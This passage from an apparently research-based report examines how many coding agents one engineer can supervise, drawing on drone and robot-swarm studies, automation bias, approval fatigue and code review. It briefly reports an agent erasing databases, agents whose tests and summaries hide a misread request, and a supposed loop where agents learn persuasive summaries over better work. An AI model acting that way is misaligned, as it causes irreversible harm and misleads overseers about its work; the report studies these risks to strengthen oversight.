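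For this reason alexriosme advises engineers to turn off notifications and check the agents' results only between their own tasks. This advice conflicts with the drone research, in which most of the waiting came from problems that operators hadn't noticed. A silent count of waiting sessions at the edge of the screen might help engineers notice them without being interrupted, if they get into the habit of checking it after each review. An urgent problem, such as an agent about to delete data, would still justify an alarm.

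### What interleaving tasks does to the agent

Coding agents also do worse when they switch between unfinished tasks. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of models and coding tools on 200 programming tasks from 19 Python projects. Each task consisted of several requests. In one version, the agent received these requests one after another. In the other, it worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same project between requests. Every task had its own copy of the code, but all five shared one conversation. The study tested only the final code for the main task.

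On average, the agents solved about 46% of the tasks without interruptions and 34% with them, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. The gap ranged from 6 to 15 points. Claude Opus 5, which did best without interruptions, fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. Because each agent attempted each task in both versions, harder tasks can't explain the gap. However, Chang and colleagues chose the tasks partly based on earlier test runs, so the average might differ for ordinary programming work.

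The copies of the code preserved the agents' earlier changes, but the agents still lost track of what remained to be done or confused the requirements of different tasks. One agent, asked to submit its work on the main task, planned to include changes from the other tasks as well. Switching also increased token use. The stages in which agents returned to the main task used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as the whole uninterrupted session. Much of this may come from repeatedly processing the history of the other tasks.

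The gap averaged 8.1 points when the other tasks changed different files in the same folders as the main task, and 14.9 when they changed files elsewhere. All seven combinations showed this pattern. Nearby work may have given the agents information they could reuse, but the two groups contained different main tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

Chang and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap with an add-on that selects the parts of the conversation relevant to the current task and keeps a short record of that task's requirements and progress. With the add-on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved from 31.5% to 47% on the interrupted tasks, and GLM-5.3 improved from 43% to 48.5%. For both models, selecting the relevant history accounted for more of the improvement than keeping the record did.

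Engineers who run parallel sessions normally avoid this problem, because each session has its own conversation. The result is a reason not to give a new task to a session with unfinished work just because its window is open. Doing so would save the engineer from starting another session, but it would make the agent more likely to fail at the first task. With separate sessions, each agent has only one task to keep track of, and only the engineer has to switch.

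## How automation changes the number one person can supervise

Researchers have reported one person supervising anything from a single drone to a swarm of more than a hundred vehicles. The number varies mostly with how many decisions the software makes without the person, but also with the task and how researchers judge whether the person is coping. For such reasons, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to define one swarm size that a person can manage.

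The same number of vehicles can feel easier or harder to monitor depending on how many there were a moment earlier. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones crossing a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and people had to report its colour and rate their mental workload. They tended to find a clip easier if the previous one had slightly fewer drones, and harder if it had slightly more. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but people became less accurate after an increase of that size. The effects were modest, and people only had to watch the drones. Still, an engineer who closes one of six coding-agent sessions may not feel much relief straight away.

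### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how much of a decision a machine makes. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the 2007 paper by Cummings and colleagues, merges some of these levels, leaving six. This report adds the coding examples in the last column.

| Level | What the machine does | A coding agent facing a failing test |
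|---|---|---|
| I | Offers no help | Leaves the fix to the engineer |
| II | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every fix it can find |
| III | Offers a selection of options | Lists the best three |
| IV | Suggests one option and acts if the person approves | Proposes a fix and waits |
| V | Suggests one option and acts unless the person vetoes it in time | Announces a fix and starts in 30 seconds |
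| VI | Decides and acts alone | Fixes the code |

Levels IV (management by consent) and V (management by exception) differ most when the operator is busy. A vehicle managed by consent waits until the operator gets to it, which causes delays, while one managed by exception goes ahead without the operator checking its decisions.

One system can combine several levels of automation. A drone may fly itself at level VI, propose routes at level IV and leave the choice of target entirely to the operator. Cummings and colleagues therefore rate each of the three control loops separately.

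### The 2007 comparison

Cummings and colleagues collected earlier studies of people controlling several vehicles. For each study, they recorded the largest number of vehicles one person had controlled effectively and estimated the levels of automation. They rated flight control at level VI in every study, so the table shows levels only for navigation and mission management.

| What one person supervised | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles |
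|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance drone, no aids | I | I | 1 |
| Reconnaissance drones with autopilot | IV | I | 2 |
| Reconnaissance drones with automatic alerts | I | IV | 2 |
| Drones with a decision aid | IV–V | IV | 4 |
| Combat drones with proposed plans | IV | IV | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | IV | III–IV | 5 |
| Munitions that search an area together | VI | IV–V | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | VI | IV | 12 |
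| Airliners, in air traffic control | V | Not applicable | 11 |

One person can generally supervise more vehicles as automation increases. With little automation, people managed one or two. They managed four or five when navigation was partly automated and the system needed their approval for mission decisions. Cummings and colleagues link the further rise, to between eight and twelve, to management by exception, in which the system acts unless the operator objects, for navigation, mission decisions or both.

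The table only partly supports that last step. The missile operators approved mission decisions by consent, as did the people who managed four drones, but the missiles navigated on their own. The study with a decision aid already had some navigation by exception, and its figure was still only four. Fully automated navigation fits the two highest drone and missile figures better than navigation by exception does.

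The vehicles themselves also help explain these figures. A cruise missile flies fast and does not return, so there is little time or fuel for an operator to do more than choose its target. The figure of eight munitions is based on the assumption that they could coordinate among themselves, which real ones could not yet do. Each airliner has pilots on board, so an air traffic controller with eleven aircraft does less work than eleven drone operators would.

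Cummings and colleagues warn that their automation levels are approximate. They assigned the levels afterwards to studies designed to answer other questions, and in many of the simulations the level changed during use. The studies also share no common measure of success, because researchers usually relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. All the drone and missile studies took place in simulators. The table is reasonable evidence that automation raises the number one person can supervise, but not that the number under consent, for example, is exactly four.

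### Adding a second drone

The first three rows of the table come from work by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang. In US Army crews, one person flies the drone and another operates its camera. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (2003), Wickens, Dixon and Chang gave both jobs to one person.

Each of 36 student pilots flew one mission with a single drone and another with two, which appeared on separate screens. They had to fly to ten targets and answer questions about what they saw there. On the way, they looked for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges for faults. Twelve pilots steered by hand and read everything on the screen, twelve steered by hand but heard the instructions and fault alarms, and twelve typed in coordinates for an autopilot to follow.

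| Group | Bunkers found, one drone | Bunkers found, two drones | Faults noticed, one drone | Faults noticed, two drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | 57% | 40% | 85% | 73% |
| Steering by hand, with sound | 45% | 28% | 92% | 98% |
| Autopilot | 92% | 79% | 93% | 83% |

Sound helped pilots notice faults and the autopilot helped them find bunkers, but neither helped with the other task. The autopilot helped partly because pilots who steered by hand sometimes strayed off course and never had the bunker in view. But pilots with an autopilot also found more of the bunkers that did appear on the screen, which suggests that steering by hand took up attention.

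With two drones, pilots stayed on course and answered questions about their main targets roughly as well as with one, but they were worse at searching for things nobody had pointed out to them. An engineer who opens another session may similarly keep finishing changes on time but become less likely to spot an unexpected problem in the code.

Pilots found a smaller percentage of the bunkers with two drones than with one, but more bunkers in total. If each drone passes ten bunkers, a pilot steering by hand finds 5.7 with one drone and 8 with two. With an autopilot, the figures are 9.2 and 15.8. The experiment can therefore support a limit of two drones if the aim is to find as many bunkers as possible, or one if the aim is to miss as few as possible in a given area.

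### Consent or veto

Heath Ruff and colleagues compared consent and exception with people supervising up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and colleagues, consent produced the best performance, situation awareness ratings and trust, and higher levels of automation made people perform worse. When the automation was less reliable, people trusted it less and did worse, especially with more drones. The study stopped at four drones, so it can't show whether consent would have worked with eight.

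The four-drone experiment on waiting times gave some support to management by exception. In busy sessions, operators did better when the system fired automatically unless they vetoed it than when they had the scheduling aid. Arming and firing at a target already in the plan is a routine step, so having to approve it each time adds work and rarely improves the decision.

Cummings and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. Management by consent can overload an operator with requests for approval. Management by exception suits emergencies such as shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to danger, but it is risky in uncertain situations because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them.

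The case for management by exception is weaker for coding agents than for drones, because a coding agent can usually wait. A 30-second veto window is of little use to an engineer who is five minutes into reviewing another session, because the agent will act before the engineer sees the announcement. In practice, the agent is then working at level VI. That is acceptable for an edit in the agent's own copy of the code, which the engineer can throw away. Management by consent is safer for deleting data or releasing software to customers, even if the agent sits idle for an hour.

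### Where more vehicles stop helping

A person who can cope with five drones may not achieve more with five than with four. Cummings and colleagues describe a model that tries to determine whether adding drones helps by giving each mission a penalty, which includes fuel, missed targets and delays due to slow or inefficient decisions by the operator. The researchers combined data from people who controlled simulated combat drones with a computer search for solutions with low penalties.

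Costs were lowest with two to four drones, and performance became significantly worse beyond about five. The table's figure of five is therefore close to the point where performance deteriorates, not the best number to use. The model also applies to only one kind of mission. In the same line of research, operators with little to do performed well whatever decision support they had, but problems appeared when the pace increased.

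In Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, the number of objects collected similarly rose as teams grew to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects in eight minutes than teams of two, but they reached objects deeper in the maze, so the difference in work was larger than the difference in objects collected.

People with six or eight robots also lost more of them. They more often failed to get every robot out of the maze by the end, and any left inside counted as destroyed. Some had misjudged how fast the robots moved, and others had sent out too many near the end. With more robots, people were also worse at choosing which one to help next. Crandall and Cummings estimated this by comparing people's choices with a nearly optimal order from a simulation.

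The best team size of four to six robots depends partly on the scoring, which added one point for each object and subtracted one for each lost robot. With no penalty for lost robots, teams of six or eight would have scored at least as well as teams of four. With a penalty of ten points per robot, a smaller team would have scored highest. An engineer who abandons a session may waste only a little computing time, but one who merges a faulty change may lose days. The best number of sessions for disposable experiments may therefore be far too high for changes to a payment system.

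### Commanding a hundred vehicles

In all but the largest teams discussed so far, people mostly gave orders to one vehicle at a time. One person can supervise many more when a single order goes to a group. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in a series of exercises with swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied two commanders at the last exercise, in November 2021. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

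The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The team had written a mission plan in advance, and the commander started each part when the time seemed right. On the day official visitors watched, the opening part contained eight orders, each for several vehicles. In 35 minutes the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The vehicles were not all active at once, because batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and simulated enemies disabled many vehicles early on.

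A typical order was to survey a building. The commander could let the software choose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. Each vehicle then planned its own route and avoided obstacles. If vehicles blocked each other, they tried to resolve this themselves before the commander stepped in. A drone with a low battery could hand its task to another, and drones returned to the launch area when they finished. The commander mostly had to decide which buildings to search and how to respond to what the vehicles found.

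A ratio of 100 vehicles to one person also leaves out the other people who worked alongside the commander. They changed batteries, watched for safety problems, ran the computer that passed on orders, and walked among the landed drones to reactivate those that the simulated enemies had disabled. A team leader discussed the mission with the commander and gave instructions.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) were above the threshold for overload. The share was 16% while the visitors watched. The longest continuous period above the threshold lasted over four minutes, during a network failure in which the commander was struggling to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles.

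Overload did not depend only on the number of vehicles. The same commander was overloaded in 9.5% of estimates during a shift with 26 simulated vehicles, but in only 0.5% during a shift that began with about 90 real ones. The missions and conditions differed, so this doesn't show that more vehicles are easier to supervise, but it suggests that each vehicle was not a separate task for the commander.

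The workload estimates are less reliable than their number suggests. No eye tracker fitted under the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using average values from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The noise meter failed much of the time, and stress appears to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. Both commanders had helped build the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. The study shows that experts could run such a swarm, but it doesn't show how well other operators would do or whether a smaller swarm would have achieved as much.

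### When the group breaks down into individuals

The commanders found the work hardest when they had to choose vehicles one by one, and one said that this left no attention for higher-level tasks. In an early shift with both real and simulated drones, the software assigned either kind to an order, so one commander had to pick out only the simulated ones. The commander, who knew that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the safety crew, reported feeling "red lined".

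They had similar trouble when the displayed positions were out of date. At one point the positions were at least half a minute old, and a commander who kept giving orders anyway called this "flying blind". Precise positioning was also slow, for example when a ground robot had to stop within range of a target without being disabled itself.

The commander of a 100-vehicle swarm therefore has far fewer than 100 tasks while the software can choose and guide the vehicles, but many of the vehicles can quickly become separate tasks when the software fails. If the swarm is sized for periods when the software works well, the commander will have too many vehicles to supervise when it doesn't.

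Perkins measured a related drawback in the 2025 dissertation on fan-out. People had to command robots in groups to control large numbers of them, but doing so made it harder to see what individual robots were doing and to direct them.

Designers can reduce the loss by letting people switch between the two kinds of command. In the system that Adams and colleagues studied, the commander could address a named vehicle, a labelled group or any suitable vehicle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a second system at the same exercise, which also aimed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

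Another option was to add a second commander. In the last shift, both commanders ran the swarm together, each taking half of their area. One felt that this lowered the workload because they could trust their partner with the other half. The other felt that it raised the workload because they had to explain their actions and work out who had caused what near the boundary.

### Ratios in commercial operations

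Julie Adams, who led the swarm study, argues in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that drone delivery makes business sense at a large scale, and that this will require one person to be responsible for many drones. The US aviation regulator sponsored research by ASSURE (2021), a university research alliance, on the skills a person needs to supervise several drones in the country's airspace.

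A company's ratio of vehicles to staff can measure something different from fan-out, because the staff may share the whole fleet. Suppose that each of 200 delivery drones needs one minute of help every two hours. That adds up to 100 minutes of help an hour, which would keep three people busy 56% of the time. The ratio is 67 drones per person, but nobody is keeping track of 67 particular drones. The ratio depends mainly on how rarely a drone needs help and how quickly someone who hasn't been following it can provide that help.

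Engineers could share a pool of coding agents in the same way, but this would work only for questions that need little background. A colleague can tell an agent where the test passwords are, but they would have to learn what the task is for before they could judge whether the agent has chosen the right design. Learning that may take more time than their answer saves.

### Four ways to supervise a coding agent

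An engineer also chooses a level of automation, often without thinking of it that way. The main choices differ in what the engineer approves.

| What the engineer approves | What the agent decides alone | When the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | Very little | Before every action |
| A plan | How to carry out the plan | Once near the start, and at the end |
| The finished change | The plan and all the steps | At the end, or when it is stuck |
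| The combined result of several agents | Also how to divide the work | When all the agents have finished |

Approving each command is the most demanding form of management by consent. Suppose an agent works for 40 seconds between commands and each approval takes 10 seconds. The fan-out equation gives 40/10 + 1, or five sessions. But if the engineer also needs 20 seconds each time to find the right window and recall the task, fan-out falls to 40/30 + 1, or 2.3. The engineer would then spend the whole day approving commands and still have to review the results.

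Approving a plan takes much less attention, and it lets the engineer catch a misread request before the agent acts on it. Whether it saves time overall depends on how often the engineer catches one. Suppose reading a plan takes 3 minutes and reviewing a finished change takes 5. If every approved plan leads to an acceptable change, each change requires 8 minutes of attention. Without plans, the engineer spends only 5 minutes per attempt but has to reject some attempts and review new ones.

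Reviewing only results takes as long as approving plans first when three attempts in eight fail, because each accepted change then needs an average of 1.6 reviews, or 8 minutes. With fewer failures, reviewing only results is quicker. If the agent's plan takes only 1 minute to read, approving plans saves time when more than one attempt in six would otherwise fail. These figures ignore the agent's wasted time and assume that a bad change takes no longer to judge than a good one. A bad change may look convincing, which is a reason to approve plans somewhat more often than the calculation suggests.

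The choice can also vary within a session. An engineer might let the agent edit and test freely, ask for a plan when a change affects many files, and require approval for any command that reaches outside the agent's copy of the code. This resembles the drones that flew themselves while the operator chose the target.

### Does an orchestrator count as one worker or ten?

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called subagents, and collects their results. An engineer who gives one instruction to an orchestrator with ten subagents is in a similar position to the swarm commander who orders a survey of a building. The orchestrator decides which subagent does what, and the engineer may never see the subagents' conversations.

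For fan-out, the most useful way to count the orchestrator is by how much of the engineer's attention it needs. In the running example, an ordinary session works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the engineer's attention. Suppose the ten subagents also work for 20 minutes.

If the subagents all make the same simple replacement in different files, the engineer might spend a total of 10 minutes checking one file closely and skimming the rest. The orchestrator then counts as two ordinary sessions. Fan-out is 20/10 + 1 = 3, so the engineer can supervise three orchestrators with thirty subagents in total, twenty of which are working at any time.

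If the subagents instead fix ten unrelated bugs, each fix needs its own 5-minute review, so the orchestrator takes 50 minutes of the engineer's attention and counts as ten sessions. It may also keep fewer agents working than separate sessions would. If all ten subagents finish together and wait for the last review before starting again, they work for 20 minutes out of every 70, so on average 2.9 are working. With separate sessions, the engineer could restart each agent after its own review and keep up to four working.

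The count can exceed ten if the subagents' changes depend on each other, because the engineer then has to judge each change and also whether they work together, as with the robots pushing a box. A good orchestrator may handle some of this by testing the combined code and sending faulty parts back. This saves the engineer's attention only to the extent that they can rely on its checks, since otherwise they have to redo the work.

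Perkins's trade-off also applies here. An orchestrator's summary saves the engineer from following ten conversations, but it may leave out the one in which a subagent misinterpreted its task. To find the mistake, the engineer may have to open the conversations one by one, as the swarm commanders had to pick out single vehicles. Giving each subagent a clear name, a separate record of its changes and its own stop button helps the engineer correct one without interrupting the other nine.

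## Errors that supervisors miss

An engineer can keep six coding agents busy all day, answer every question within a minute and still merge code that does the wrong thing. Fan-out, the number of machines working at once, does not measure how likely the supervisor is to notice such a mistake. The automation that lets one person run more machines also gives that person less reason to look closely at any of them.

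### Complacency, automation bias and being out of the loop

Complacency means that people stop checking a machine because it usually works. An engineer who stops opening test logs because the last fifty were fine has become complacent, even if the next one is fine too.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of checking it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, for example by accepting a faulty fix that an agent recommends. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. For example, an engineer may not look for a security hole because the automated reviewer reported none.

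The out-of-the-loop problem affects people who watch a machine do the work instead of doing it themselves. They notice failures later, take in information more passively, and need time to work out what has happened before they can step in, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). Earlier research cited in the paper found that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. A few weeks of coding agents working smoothly are therefore poor evidence that an engineer could take over from the agents.

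These problems differ from overload, where a person has more work than they have time for. An overloaded engineer knows that some code is unread, but extra time would not necessarily help a complacent engineer, who sees no need to read it.

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do when an engineer supervises several coding agents. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. Telling engineers to be careful, or adding a second reviewer who trusts the same test results, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

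### Supervising with little to do

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Overall, the operators were distracted almost half the time.

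Some distracted operators still performed well. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the runner-up did only 1% worse despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He switched his attention back periodically, just often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

An engineer waiting for one long run is in a similar position. Checking on the agent periodically should work well when it has stopped for input, but less well when it has misinterpreted its task and still looks active.

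### False alarms and missed faults

Alerts can spare people from constant watching only if they are reliable. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested unreliable alerts in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one simulated drone while reporting on targets, spotting camouflaged objects and watching gauges, the same kinds of task as in Wickens's 2003 experiment with one and two drones. The gauges showed ten faults, each lasting 30 seconds.

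One group of pilots had no alerts, another had perfect alerts, and the other two had alerts that were 60% reliable. In one of those two groups, the alerts gave three false alarms and missed one fault. In the other, they gave one false alarm and missed three faults. Pilots knew whether their alerts were perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

The middle columns of the table cover faults that occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target. The last two columns cover quiet periods, when every group noticed every fault.

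| Alerts | Faults noticed when busy | Response time when busy | Camouflaged objects found | Share of looking time spent on gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 seconds | 89% | 13.0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 seconds | 82% | 5.7% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 seconds | 75% | 11.3% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 seconds | 61% | 18.6% |

Busy pilots with unreliable alerts noticed far fewer faults than busy pilots with no alerts. Wickens and colleagues explain this in terms of compliance, which is how readily people respond when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is how far they trust that nothing is wrong when no alert sounds.

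False alarms mainly reduced compliance. Pilots who expected them took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with perfect alerts, and then spent about 7 more seconds checking that the fault was real. Misses mainly reduced reliance. Pilots who expected misses responded quickly to alerts but looked at the gauges more than pilots who had no alerts. The extra looking did not help them notice more faults, and they seemed to find fewer camouflaged objects, although that difference was not statistically significant.

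With only about ten pilots in each group and ten faults per pilot, the exact percentages are uncertain. The alerts were also unusually bad. Earlier work by Wickens and Dixon suggests that this kind of automation stops being useful below about 70% reliability, which is unrelated to the 70% limit on utilisation.

Software engineers see both kinds of error. A test that fails at random gives false alarms, and people soon start rerunning it without reading the error message. A thin test suite misses faults, so engineers have to keep reading the code, but they won't see the need if they don't know the suite is thin.

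Permission requests are an extreme case. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a week and one of the actions would do harm, an engineer who approves everything without reading is right 99.5% of the time. The drone pilots could ignore an alert they doubted, but an agent waits for an answer, so engineers who have stopped trusting the requests will probably approve them quickly instead of responding late.

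### Proposals that are usually right

In Heath Ruff's experiments, people also lost trust in automation when it was unreliable and they had more drones. But *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* adds that trust improved when people actively helped plan and carry out decisions. If the same holds for coding agents, engineers who help write the plan may be more willing to leave an agent alone, though this would not show that their trust was justified.

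The same paper describes an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators trusted the automation too much. The operators supervised four, six and eight simulated combat drones, which proposed targets and routes. They could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. They fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and under the higher levels of automation they destroyed more objects that were not targets.

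These drones needed the operator's consent before they attacked, and the operators gave it. Requiring approval can't ensure that people check a proposal before they approve it.

In the best-known military case, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003 (the paper says 2004), killing three people. The system fired unless its operators stopped it, and they had about 15 seconds to do so. Its displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators said they lacked training in a very complex system.

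This case is better evidence that giving operators a few seconds to veto is a weak safeguard than that misplaced trust caused the deaths. The paper treats the case as automation bias, and the operators may well have trusted the system too much. But a sceptical operator with a wrong display and 15 seconds to decide might have done the same.

### Faulty code can look finished

Anyone who looks at a robot stopped in front of a wall can see that something is wrong, but a supervisor can miss faulty code because it may compile, pass its tests and come with a confident summary.

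Suppose Amelia, the developer in the earlier example, tells session C to skip a record when the retries run out. She means that the import tool should set the record aside for someone to fix. The agent takes "skip" to mean "discard", writes a test confirming that the import continues, and reports that all tests pass. Everything in its report is true, and nobody notices the mistake until a customer asks about a missing record.

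Amelia could have caught this by reading the few lines that handle a failed record, but she had no particular reason to check those lines. An engineer has to suspect a problem in the code before looking for it, whereas the operator of a stopped robot can already see the problem that needs solving.

### How developers check their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of them used agents daily, and twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

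They did much of their supervision before the agent wrote any code. They kept files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, discussed plans with it, and split large tasks into small ones they could test separately. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others used the default settings.

The developers rarely watched an agent work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked usually skimmed. They suspected trouble when a run took unusually long or a conversation dragged on. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that people skipped watching because their tasks were small and quick. If so, the habit was reasonable, but it becomes riskier as developers give agents longer tasks.

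Developers did most of their checking at the end, and they checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Developers also found that they had to review everything again after asking an agent for a correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

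To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's work by its plan, on the assumption that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists or method names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut can be sensible, but any of the four could have left Amelia's missing records unnoticed. The plan included the word "skip", the tests passed, and nothing in the summary looked odd. The last shortcut is the hardest to correct, because the people who use it don't know enough to spot their mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and thought the code looked fine, though he said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

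Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing their answers helps catch a random slip by one agent, but not a misreading that both agents share because the prompt is ambiguous.

Interviews can't show how many defects these habits let through, and the heavy users in this study may not be typical. But people have little reason to falsely admit to shortcuts that make them look careless, so the study is good evidence that experienced developers take them.

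### Approving without reading

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such lapses result largely from how companies design agents. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks the user for approval. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. They also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the skill needed to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same irony in industrial automation in 1983, where operators became less prepared to handle rare failures as machines did more of the work.

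They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads well, the agents may learn to write convincing summaries instead of doing better work.

The first part of the argument fits the drone experiments and the interviews, but the rest has less support. The paper cites reports of approval fatigue but doesn't give a rate for it, and some of its evidence on fading skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays. The feedback loop is a plausible danger, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

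Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, since the experienced Claude Code users discussed earlier had already shifted to approving fewer actions in advance and interrupting more often.

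A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are still checking. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals increase both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. They recommend recording when people reject a proposal and why.

A more direct test is to plant known errors in an agent's output, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest as one way to measure supervision. Suppose a team plants 20 errors and the reviewer finds 12, or 60%. If the reviewer also finds 30 real defects in the same period, there were probably about 50 in total, so the reviewer missed about 20. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. The team also has to remove every planted error before release.

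Other remedies change what the engineer does. One is to write down an expected answer before seeing the agent's. Amelia could note in a sentence what should happen to a skipped record, then compare the code with her note. Another is to ask engineers for approval only when an action has serious consequences. People may resist some of these measures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, and they warn that tracking how carefully employees review is a form of workplace surveillance.

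### What tests and version control can catch

Engineers can catch and reverse errors more easily than most drone operators can. An operator can repeat a surveillance flight but can't undo a missile strike on the wrong target. Engineers can run a change through a type checker, a test suite and an automated reviewer before anyone uses it, and if a fault still gets through, they can restore the earlier code from version control.

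Fatigue doesn't affect automated checks, so they work as well on the fiftieth change of the day as on the first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend them for anything that doesn't require judgment. One developer in the interview study went further and argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. But he added that people would have to take full responsibility for the tests and ensure that they captured everything the product's designers wanted. People would still have to make difficult judgments, but about the tests instead of the code.

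A made-up example shows which errors remain. Suppose agents produce 100 faulty changes, 80 with ordinary coding mistakes and 20 from misread requests. The tests catch 70% of the ordinary mistakes, an automated reviewer catches half of the rest, and the engineer catches half of what is left, so only 6 of the 80 reach users.

The 20 changes based on misread requests pass the tests because the agent wrote the tests from the same misreading. They also pass the automated reviewer, which compares the code with the agent's description. If the engineer catches half of them, 10 reach users. Misread requests cause a fifth of the faulty changes but most of the faults that users see. An engineer who relaxes after both checks pass will probably miss more than half.

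An automated reviewer would do better if it could compare the code with the original request, but it could still make mistakes. Richard and colleagues discuss language models that judge records of other agents' work. In the first benchmark with expert ratings, no such judge did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. It may therefore be safer to give a reviewing model the request and the code without the first agent's explanation.

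Errors also differ in how easily an engineer can reverse them.

| Error | What is likely to catch it | How easily the engineer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't compile | The compiler, within seconds | Nothing to undo |
| A change that breaks an existing feature | Tests, if they cover the feature | Easily, by restoring the old code |
| A misread request | Someone who knows what the request meant | Easily at first, but less so once other code depends on it |
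| A security hole | A specialist or an automated scan, but not reliably | The code easily, but not the theft of any data |
| Deleted data or a message sent to customers | A permission rule, before the action | Data only from a backup, and the message not at all |

The last row covers actions outside the repository, which version control cannot undo. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that erased databases. Restoring an earlier version of the code would not recover the erased data, and reviewing the finished change would come too late because the damage occurs while the agent is working.

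For such actions, a fixed rule is safer than a tired person's approval. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks each action against written rules before the agent carries it out, and blocks any action that breaks a rule. These rules work best for actions that someone can define precisely, such as "never delete a table in the customer database". They can't cover every harmful action, so it also helps to limit what the agent can reach. If an engineer gives an agent a copy of the database and no password for the real one, a careless approval could let the agent destroy the copy but not the original.

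## Reviewing and merging the code

The basic fan-out equation assumes that an interaction takes the same time no matter how long the agent has worked alone, and that sessions don't affect each other. Neither assumption fits parallel coding well, because an agent that works longer usually leaves more code to read, and changes from different sessions eventually have to work together in one program.

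### Longer runs and longer reviews

In the robot races, people needed about the same effort per command whether their robots were simple or clever. To allow for code review, interaction time can have a fixed part and a part that grows with the run:

IT = *a* + *r* × NT

Here *a* is the time any intervention takes, such as finding the session and writing the next prompt, and *r* is the minutes of review that each minute of agent work creates. Putting this into FO = NT/IT + 1 gives

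FO = 1 + NT / (*a* + *r* × NT)

This is an illustration derived from the fan-out equation, not a published model. The table uses made-up values of 3 minutes for *a* and 0.25 for *r*. The last column shows the ordinary equation's result if every interaction takes 5.5 minutes.

| Length of run | Interaction time | Fan-out | Fan-out with 5.5-minute interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
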